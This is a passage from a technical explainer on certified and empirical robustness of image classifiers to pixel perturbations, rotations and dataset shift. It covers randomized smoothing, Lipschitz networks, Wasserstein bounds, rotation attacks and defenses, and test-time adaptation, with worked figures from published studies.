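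The least favorable f would give class A the region that contains a share pA of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. The ratio of the two clouds' densities depends only on the position along the direction of δ, so that region consists of everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, on the side away from the altered image. The problem now has one dimension. Measured from x along δ, the boundary lies at σΦ⁻¹(pA), and the center of the second cloud lies at d. Class A's share of the second cloud is then

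Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

This exceeds one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(pA), and that bound is R when pB = 1 − pA. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, so A still wins. At a length of 0.64, the share could fall to 50%. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how far the runner-up's share can rise, and R is the distance at which the two limits meet.

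The proof assumes nothing about the network, not even that its output changes smoothly. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose vote changes. A particular network may well be stable beyond R.

### Accuracy and sampling cost

A classifier that always answers "cat" is useless, yet its certified radius is infinite. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

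On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with one classifier and 37% at radius 1 with another that used twice as much noise. Accuracy on clean images, without a certificate, was 67% for the first and 57% for the second. At σ = 1, certified accuracy was still 12% at radius 3, but clean accuracy was only 44%. The base classifier has to work on heavily noisy images, so the team trained it with noise of the same strength. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy falls sharply without such training.

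Certification was slow because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance that each certificate is false. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They certified 500 images, since all 50,000 in the validation set would have taken about two months on one processor. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

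Certifying larger radii soon requires an impractical number of copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/n) at this level of confidence. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

Better base classifiers have since raised the scores considerably. The main advance was to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together serve as the base classifier f. For such a system, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured an accuracy of 74.4% on clean images and a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image.

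Sun and colleagues also tried to avoid having to pick one noise level for all images. A second smoothed network picks σ for each image, and the procedure certifies one radius within which σ stays the same and another within which the predicted label does. The final radius is the smaller of the two. On ImageNet this certified more images than an earlier method with variable noise, for example 48.0% against 41.0% at radius 1. But the plain system with σ = 0.5 certified even more at every radius they list up to 1.5. It cannot reach radius 2, where the plain system with σ = 1 certified 24.0% against 17.0% for variable σ. The main advantage of variable noise on ImageNet is therefore that nobody has to choose a radius in advance. The method takes about 60% more time than standard smoothing.

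### Certificates without sampling

Another kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a two-class network outputs a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other, and moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. K is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score is 0.8 and K is 1, the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.8. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, with no sampling and no chance of a false certificate.

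It is hard to find a value of K that is both valid and small. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid value, but it can be very large. If each of 30 layers can stretch some input by a factor of 1.2, the product is 237 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.003, even if no single input is stretched by all 30 layers.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network from operations that cannot stretch distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector but keep its length. It combines information from neighboring parts of the image by shifting some features by one position, where most image networks use convolutions. The whole network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and the bound is much tighter. Earlier networks of this type mostly had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from growing further. LipNeXt has up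 to two billion, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with size.

At radius 1 it certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. At radius 36/255, or about 0.14, a second version certified 41.2%. That is only half a point more than a competitor that had trained on additional generated images, which LipNeXt's ImageNet versions did not use. Smoothing still certifies far more images at radius 1:

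| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | 100,000 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, tested by Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

Based on these numbers, a user with enough compute and time for the sampling would choose smoothing. LipNeXt suits applications where predictions are needed immediately or where even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable.

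### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Several groups have tried to keep the accuracy of smoothing while avoiding most of its computation. Lin and colleagues run the network on the clean image, approximate it by a linear function around that image, and estimate how noise would spread its outputs. They then sample from this approximate distribution, which takes very little computation. The method is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They present the certificate as formally valid, but the linear approximation assumes small noise, and the confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. A careful user would therefore want to check the approximation at the noise level in use.

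*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) weakens the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a test that needs less computation, and uses unlabeled calibration images to set how strict the test must be. ProxC guarantees that, on average, the test approves at most a share α of future inputs when a perturbation has changed their prediction, but it guarantees nothing for any particular image. With α = 5% and a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of images using one network run for the test and 50 for the prediction. Standard smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs.

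The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the method approves 56% of them, an attacker could have changed up to 9% of the approved predictions. Dataset shift is a worse problem, because the calibration images must come from the same distribution as the future inputs before any attack. A hospital that calibrated the test on its old scanner would lose the guarantee when it bought a new one. A certificate from Cohen and colleagues' method, by contrast, is valid for any image from any source.

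Small changes to the procedure can also destroy the guarantee without any visible sign. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can give a false radius if noisy copies on which the network is unsure are discarded and only the remaining votes are counted. Suppose the filter discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the rest get the label A. Using pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 with σ = 0.5 gives the familiar radius of 0.64. But class A accounts for only 9% of all the copies and class B for 1%, and the share that the filter discards can change as the image changes. Putting 0.09 and 0.01 into the formula gives a valid radius of 0.25. The paper also reports real cases, in a published system, where the label changed inside the radius calculated from the filtered votes.

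### Fog and new hospitals

None of these radii is nearly large enough to cover an ordinary change of conditions. Suppose a light fog changes a typical value in a 224 × 224 color image by 20 gray levels. The l2 size of that change is 20/255 × √150,528, or about 30, which is almost 50 times the radius of 0.64. Brightening every value by 10 gray levels makes a change of about 15. Neither change makes the object much harder for people to recognize, but the l2 distances are large because they combine small changes across all the pixels. The classifier may still label the foggy picture correctly, but the certificate for the clear picture doesn't guarantee that it will.

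Images from a new hospital show different patients, so they are not altered versions of the old images. Smoothing can still certify a prediction on a new image, but a wrong prediction can also have a large certified radius. The share of images that are both certified and correct has to be measured on a test set, and measuring it for the new hospital requires labeled images from there.

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, like noise training, made classifiers more robust to corruptions of fine detail but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues state that adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness to natural variation, and they treat attacks as a separate problem from changes of equipment, patients or scanning protocol. They cite a review of 516 studies of AI diagnosis from medical images, fewer than 6% of which included any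 external validation.

Their own remedy is to train for both. The classification loss uses the adversarial copy of each image, and AugMix's consistency loss covers the clean, augmented and adversarial copies. On X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images, they report better resistance to attacks and better accuracy under shift than the alternatives they tried, with high accuracy on clean images. However, the shift was a synthetic change of contrast applied to existing images, and their method also used contrast changes in training. The results therefore don't show how the networks would do at another hospital.

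### Certifying accuracy on a shifted population

The proofs so far each cover a single image. A user facing dataset shift would rather have a lower bound on accuracy over the whole target distribution, which requires a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source examples must move to match the target distribution. A Wasserstein distance of 0.1 can mean that every image moves by 0.1, or that one in ten moves by 1 and the rest don't move.

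Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned this into a training method. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′, for instance the squared distance, and let ρ be the average cost of the shift. For any positive number γ,

average target loss ≤ γρ + average over the source of max over x′ of [ L(x′, y) − γ c(x, x′) ]

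To see why, take an input that the shift moves from x to x′. Its new loss equals the bracket plus γ times the cost of the move. The bracket cannot exceed its maximum, and the costs average to ρ. Training lowers the right-hand side, which amounts to adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the bracket has a single peak and gradient steps find it reliably, whereas ordinary adversarial training may miss the maximum. But a large γ also makes γρ grow quickly, so the bound is useful only for small shifts. Sinha and colleagues describe the robustness they can prove as moderate.

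For deep networks this is a serious restriction. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, point out that bounds of this family depend on how sharply the network can change, and that the necessary constant becomes extremely large in deep networks. They avoid it by using noise, as Cohen and colleagues did. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and classifies the result once, with no vote. If the Wasserstein distance between source and target is at most ε, then

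accuracy on target ≥ accuracy on source − erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

The function erf rises from 0 toward 1, so the guaranteed accuracy falls as the shift grows. The proof again compares the two clouds of noisy copies. When an image moves by a distance d, the part of its old and new clouds that does not overlap has probability erf(d / (2√2 σ)), and the chance of a correct answer can change by no more than this. Averaging this bound over all images gives the result. Because the curve flattens as d grows, the average bound is no larger when images move by different distances than when they all move by the average distance.

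The guarantee takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds and covered the whole distribution, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed the same number for one image. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the shift grows. With σ = 0.5 and a source accuracy of 60%, the guaranteed accuracy is 52% at an average shift of 0.1, 22% at 0.5, and zero at 0.84. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, a shift of 0.84 changes each value by little more than half a gray level. The light fog described above is a shift 36 times as large.

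Kumar and colleagues certify robustness to much larger shifts by measuring distance in the parameters of a known transformation. For color shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to the powers θR, θG and θB, and then rescale the image. The size of the shift is the Euclidean length of the vector θ, so doubling red and halving green has a size of 1.4, although the pixel distance may be very large. They also add the noise to θ, so the classifier sees a randomly recolored version of each image. With suitable randomization, the guarantee can hold for shifts of any size. A version that keeps one color channel at random has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under any such color shift.

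This result is strong because it relies on a strong assumption. If no setting of θ turns the old image into the new one, the distance between them is defined as infinite. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a camera that adds a color cast and even a faint blur. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather to future work.

The theorem also assigns an infinite distance to any move between examples with different labels, so each class must be as common in the target as in the source. The two collections in the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues would fail this condition however similar their images were, because malignant nodules were much more common in one of them. The certificate therefore covers some covariate shifts but no label shift.

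Finally, the user has to supply ε and cannot determine it from a folder of new images. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 50 gray levels are 76 apart in l2 distance, so even two small samples from the same camera look far apart when matched image by image. A manufacturer that knows the tolerance of its color sensors could set ε from that, but a clinic with a few hundred scans from an unfamiliar machine has no comparable figure.

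## Rotated images as a test and as training data

A photograph taken with a slightly tilted phone shows the same objects as a level one, but most of its pixel values differ, so a certificate based on pixel distance rarely covers it. The tilt is a single number, however, so searching over possible tilts is far easier than searching over thousands of pixel values. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched over small rotations and shifts to measure how much they can harm an image classifier.

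With (0, 0) at the center of the image, their transformation moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

θ is the angle, and δu and δv are the horizontal and vertical shifts. The team allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of small handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Rotating a pixel at (10, 0) by 30° moves it to (8.7, 5), between grid positions, so the program interpolates by taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. It fills the empty parts of the frame with black.

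### Three ways to search for a harmful rotation

The team compared three searches:

- Gradient search starts from a random transformation and takes 200 small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss.
- Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, 775 combinations in all, and counts the image as wrong if any of them fools the network.
- Worst-of-k search tries k random transformations and keeps the most harmful one. The team mostly used k = 10.

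The accuracy of ordinary networks was as follows:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random transformation | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Gradient search | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst of ten | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Grid search | 26% | 3% | 31% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a gradient search of 200 steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random try. Engstrom and colleagues found that many local peaks of the loss are low, unlike with pixel perturbations, and a gradient search gets stuck on the nearest one. On MNIST, the loss also had large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles at which a network misclassifies an image often lie in several separate ranges.

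For dataset shift, the row for one random transformation matters most, because a carelessly held camera is tilted at random, not at the angle that is worst for the classifier. Even one random transformation lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 32 points. Cropping is not the main cause of such drops. When the team put the images on a larger black canvas, so that rotation cut nothing off, grid search still lowered accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet.

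Grid search can miss harmful angles between its grid points, but probably misses few. When Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tried 7,500 combinations in some of the experiments in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, accuracy fell only slightly further.

### Augmentation, worst-of-ten training and voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift each training image at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried worst-of-ten training, which draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is a rough version of Mądry's min-max training that replaces the gradient search with random tries. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

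Voting is used only at prediction time. The program makes several copies of the incoming image, randomly rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5%, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. This can work because a random transformation fools the network much less often than the worst one does. The method resembles randomized smoothing but has no proof of robustness.

Accuracy under grid search was:

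| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 3% | 31% | 40% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 96% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Worst of ten | 97% | 69% | 53% | 56% |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but did little on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy on randomly transformed images from 63% to 69% and lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Widening the training range to 40° brought accuracy under grid search to 34%, the best result for augmentation alone. Worst-of-ten training with voting reached 56%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. Voting can also reduce accuracy. It lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under grid search from 26% to 19%, perhaps because some copies of a digit already turned by 30° end up at 45°.

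Networks trained on rotated images can also overfit to what fills the empty corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black corners scored 60% under grid search with black corners but 41% when the corners held a mirror image of the picture.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml added a consistency loss like AugMix's, applied to each image and its rotated copy. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised accuracy under grid search from 58% to 73% with random rotations and from 71% to 77% with worst-of-ten training. They also proved that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough model can be robust to rotation without losing clean accuracy, provided that rotation within the allowed range never changes the correct label. With CIFAR-10's finite training set, clean accuracy fell by one or two points. On photographs of house numbers, which naturally appear at various angles, clean accuracy rose from 95.5% to about 96%.

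### Why robustness to pixel changes did not carry over

Engstrom and colleagues also tested rotated images on networks adversarially trained against small pixel changes. Under grid search, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%.

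Rotations barely overlap with the small pixel changes used in adversarial training. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 5° moves a point at the middle of its edge by 1.4 pixels. If a sharp black-and-white boundary runs through that point, some pixel values change by up to 255 gray levels, whereas adversarial training typically allows 8, so the network has never trained on anything like a rotation. Attacks that combined both kinds of change lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

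Pixel training may even make networks less robust to rotation. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that networks with stronger pixel training did worse under rotations and shifts, but better under small local distortions. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020), training on images that keep only the features useful against pixel attacks did not improve robustness to spatial attacks.

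### Networks with rotation built in

Another option is to build the network so that rotation cannot change its answer. A layer f is equivariant to a rotation R if rotating its input changes its output in a matching, predictable way:

f(Rx) = R′f(x)

A classifier is invariant if its final output does not change at all, so that f(Rx) = f(x).

The standard design for quarter turns applies every filter in four orientations and keeps all four output maps. When the image turns by 90°, each map turns with it and the four maps swap places. Averaging over maps and positions then gives the same result for all four orientations, whatever the filters' weights. This invariance is exact because, as *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out, a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels and needs no interpolation.

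But a guarantee for 90°, 180° and 270° covers none of the rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tested. Using the same grid search, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml measured 17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with this guarantee and 10% for an ordinary one. Training with random rotations raised these to 72% and 58%. The design clearly helps, but an ordinary network trained with random rotations and the consistency loss did just as well.

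Some networks use filters designed for every angle. Their equivariance is exact for a continuous image but approximate on a grid of pixels, where most rotations need interpolation. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) bounds the error of a whole network at any angle and shows that this error approaches zero as the pixels get smaller. But a camera's pixels have a fixed size, and *Trajectory Prediction using Equivariant Continuous Convolution* (2020) warns that on square grids the error can cancel the practical advantage of equivariance.

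This may have happened in an experiment in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018). Rotations of up to 10° made a network designed for all angles misclassify MNIST images in 4.8% of tries, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary network and 0.9% for one designed for quarter turns. Cropping causes a further loss, because turning a square image by 30° pushes about 15% of it out of the frame, and no filter design can recover that part.

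Newer designs mostly extend the exact guarantee to other kinds of network. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves it for quarter turns in Mamba, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) uses hexagonal patches to make a transformer, another patch-based network, compatible with turns of 60°.

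### Certificates for a range of angles

A certificate for a range of angles proves that the classifier gives the same answer for one image at every angle in the range, including those a grid search skips. A natural approach is to smooth over the angle by classifying many randomly rotated copies and taking a vote. The usual proof for this method requires rotations to add up, so that turning an image by 15° twice gives the same result as turning it once by 30°. Interpolation breaks this rule because each turn averages neighboring pixels again.

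Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, get around this by going back to pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles in the range.
2. Use randomized smoothing to compute a certified l2 radius at each of these angles, and call the smallest one R.
3. Compute M, an upper limit on the l2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled version.
4. If M is less than R and the predicted class is the same at all sampled angles, the prediction holds for the whole range.

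M depends on how fast pixel values can change with the angle. Pixels entering from outside the frame would make those values jump, so the method blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This discards about a fifth of a square picture.

Li and colleagues certified correct answers for rotations of up to 30° either way on 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. Under attack, the certified system was 69% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 21% for an ordinary network, but on ImageNet the difference was only 38% to 37%.

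Safety engineers may want a certificate with no chance of error. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) studies aircraft that detect runways while landing. Its program, Super-DeepG, finds two straight lines for each pixel that enclose the pixel's value as the rotation angle changes. It then calculates which outputs the network could produce from any image between the lines. Splitting the range of angles into narrower intervals makes the lines fit more tightly. On MNIST, for angles of up to 30°, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 images with intervals of 6°. With intervals of 1°, it certified 98, all the images that the network classified correctly. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for an older program that achieved the same result.

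The certified share falls quickly on harder images. Super-DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, but only 18% of Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5°. These certificates cover only flat pictures rotated by software, whereas a real camera can also tilt in other directions. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) computed certificates for several camera movements. On CIFAR-10, 69% of cases passed for a roll of up to 5°, which rotates the picture, but only 10% passed for a pitch of up to 5°, which changes its perspective. No cases passed for traffic-sign networks, but the calculation often ran out of time, so this does not prove that a small tilt would fool them.

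### Rotated images and current models

A newer approach turns the image upright before classifying it. FoCal, the method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), uses large pretrained models to choose the most typical-looking version of an image. In a test with rotations in steps of 45°, FoCal reached 72.1% accuracy without rotation training, about the same as augmentation (72.0%), and combining the two raised accuracy only to 73.2%.

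Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, handle rotated photographs much better than rotated symbols. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs, 92% on sketches and 76% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Guessing would score 50%. A photograph of a dog and one of a guitar are easy to tell apart without comparing shapes, so the high score on photographs is weak evidence that the model can follow a rotation.

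Working out the result of a rotation without seeing it is harder still. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models what an image of text would say after a 180° rotation. Accuracy was close to zero, even for models that read the text well when shown the rotated image.

Models can also recognize what is in a picture without knowing how it is rotated. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the rotation of everyday photographs, a task on which people scored 97% to 99%. GPT-5 correctly identified the rotation of every upright image and 81% of upside-down ones, but only 41% of those turned 90° counterclockwise and 59% of those turned 270°. After training on the task, a smaller model scored about 80% on upside-down images, but its scores at 90° and 270° kept fluctuating, one rising as the other fell.

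Voting also helped GPT-4o identify how far an image had been rotated. Niu and colleagues turned each image by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked GPT-4o for the rotation of each version, subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took the majority. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o was good at recognising both. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% on images turned by 90° and from 21% to 86% on those turned by 270°. The procedure needs four model runs per image and works only if the possible rotations are known in advance, which they seldom are for photos from a hand-held camera.

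## Predicting rotation to adapt a model and to estimate its accuracy

Networks can also be trained without human labels by having them predict how far an image has been rotated. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and uses the angle as the label that the network learns to predict. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) introduced this task to let networks learn useful features from unlabeled photographs. Features that locate a dog's head and legs help a network detect that the picture is upside down, and they also help it recognize a dog. Researchers call such tasks self-supervised because the labels come from the data themselves.

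The task requires the opposite of rotation invariance. A network that gave the same output for all four quarter turns of an image would predict the same angle each time and be right for only one of the four, which is no better than guessing.

### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation prediction to adjust a classifier to each new image. Their network starts with a stack of shared layers and then splits into two heads, one that names the class and one that names the angle. Training minimizes the sum of both losses, averaged over the training images:

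L_class(x, y; θs, θc) + L_rot(x; θs, θr)

Here θs stands for the parameters of the shared layers, θc for those of the class head and θr for those of the rotation head. Only the first loss needs the label y, so the second is still available when an unlabeled image arrives. The program then does the following:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image and turn them by the four angles.
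2. Compute the rotation loss and change the shared layers slightly to lower it.
3. Repeat with fresh copies, for ten steps in all.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted shared layers and the old class head, then restore the original network.

The online version takes one step per image and keeps the change, so each prediction benefits from all the images before it. This makes sense if the images come from a source that stays the same or changes slowly.

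The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity (averaged over the 15 corruptions), and on two sets of video frames:

| Network | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Video, 7 classes | Video, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 62.7% |
| Both tasks, then left fixed | 91.9% | 66.7% | 42.4% | 63.5% |
| Adapted to each image | 92.1% | 69.0% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
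| Adapted online | 91.8% | 79.6% | 45.4% | 64.3% |

The second row is the fair baseline, because learning the extra task already helps a little. Adapting to single images gained 2.3 points over that row on CIFAR-10-C, and the online version gained 12.9. On pixelated images, the online version raised accuracy from 48% to 82%. This setting favored the online version, since all 10,000 images in a stream had the same corruption at the same severity. But the online version also beat the fixed network when the noise grew gradually stronger along the stream.

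The gains on natural shifts were smaller. The rise from 41.4% to 45.4% on video frames was measured only on the seven classes that the videos share with CIFAR-10, and one of the four points came from joint training. On all 30 classes, using an ImageNet model, the total gain was 1.6 points. Sun and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that another team collected by following CIFAR-10's procedure. Adapting to each image raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1%, which is 16 more images classified correctly.

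Adaptation also takes a lot of computation. With 32 copies per batch and ten steps, a prediction would take about 640 times as long as usual.

### When the rotation task helps

Lowering the rotation loss improves classification only if both tasks call for similar changes to the shared layers. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the class loss and the rotation loss with respect to the shared parameters. After a step of size η that lowers the rotation loss,

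new class loss ≤ old class loss − η (g_c · g_r) + ½ β η² ‖g_r‖²

where β limits how fast the gradient of the class loss can change. If g_c · g_r is positive, the class loss falls as long as the step is small enough for the second term to outweigh the third. With g_c = (3, 1) and g_r = (1, −1), the product is 2, and a step of 0.1 lowers the class loss by about 0.2. With g_r = (−1, 1), the product is −2 and the same step raises the loss by about 0.2.

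Sun and colleagues state their theorem for convex losses, but the losses of deep networks are not convex, so they checked the condition by experiment. Across the 75 test sets of CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average product of the gradients and the improvement in test error was 0.93 for single images and 0.89 for the online version.

The condition explains results well after the fact, but a user cannot check it in advance because computing g_c requires the true label. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), who include two of the method's inventors, criticize the theory for replacing one unknown, the target distribution, with another, a task whose gradients happen to correlate.

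They also describe two ways rotation can be a poor choice of task. It can be too easy, as in outdoor scenes where the horizon alone reveals the angle, or too hard, as with a frog or lizard photographed from above, which looks equally plausible at every angle. They chose five ImageNet classes that a standard network recognized about as well after a quarter turn as before. Adapting by rotation lowered accuracy on these classes.

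Their replacement task hides 75% of the image's patches and has the network reconstruct them. Twenty training steps on each image raised accuracy from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models get wrong, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The training also improved accuracy on the classes where predicting rotation had lowered it. On yearbook portraits from different decades, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

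Adapting a model with a task other than rotation can also lower its accuracy. *MT3* (2021) reports a test with BYOL, a task in which the network learns to produce matching features for two altered copies of an image. Without adaptation, the network trained with BYOL did better than the one trained with rotation, but adapting it to single images lowered its accuracy by 0.5% on average.

### Later methods and when they do harm

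Many later methods drop the second task and adapt the network using its own predictions. The best known, TENT, lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so by lowering it, TENT makes the network more confident on the new images. TENT works on batches and changes only the scale and shift settings of the normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network in a standard range. It also uses the current batch to recompute the averages that these layers need. Unlike test-time training, it needs no special head, so developers can apply it to networks already trained in the ordinary way. Its successors mainly try to make it safer. EATA skips images on which the network is too unsure, CoTTA regularly restores some of the original weights, and SAR resets the network if adaptation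 starts to collapse.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested TENT on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. It raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and from 27% to 67% under the heaviest impulse noise. Recomputing the averages, without any training step, raised accuracy by 12.2 points. TENT lowered accuracy in six conditions, all of them mild or moderate changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the original network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, about one point for the slightest change in brightness.

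Adaptation can do much more damage to other models. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods on CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it with written class names. One method, R-TPT, raised average accuracy on natural shifts from 57.2% to 59.6% but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 4.5%. The team also let changes accumulate in a method that normally restores the model after every image. Accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because early mistakes altered the model and later updates reinforced them. TENT did not collapse in this way in the 256 batches that Guha Majumdar and Saha ran, so the risk depends on the model and the method. No type of method was best on every kind of shift.

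An adapted model can also be hard to assess. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that the calibration error of a network adapted with TENT rises steadily with the severity of the corruption, for both correct and incorrect predictions. An estimate of accuracy based on the adapted model's average confidence may therefore be furthest off when the shift is most severe.

### Estimating accuracy from rotation accuracy

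While looking for ways to save computation, Sun and colleagues found that about 80% of test images had a low rotation loss, and that the remaining 20% contained most of the images the network misclassified. Images with a high rotation loss were therefore more likely to be misclassified.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, used this kind of connection to estimate a classifier's accuracy on whole datasets. Like Sun and colleagues, they trained networks on both classification and rotation prediction, but they did not adapt them. They could measure rotation accuracy on unlabeled images by turning each image four ways and counting how often the network predicted the correct angle. To convert rotation accuracy into class accuracy, they needed many test sets on which they knew both.

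They made these sets by altering labeled images. For CIFAR-10 they used the 75 sets of CIFAR-10-C and made 425 more, each with three random operations out of seven, such as sharpening, changing the brightness or rotating. They did the same with photographs of 12 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For handwritten digits they placed the MNIST test images on 1,000 different photographic backgrounds. They then fitted a line:

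class accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

In an example from their talk, Deng and colleagues imagine three test sets with rotation accuracies of 95%, 85% and 75% and class accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. A new set with a rotation accuracy of 80% would have an estimated class accuracy of 75%.

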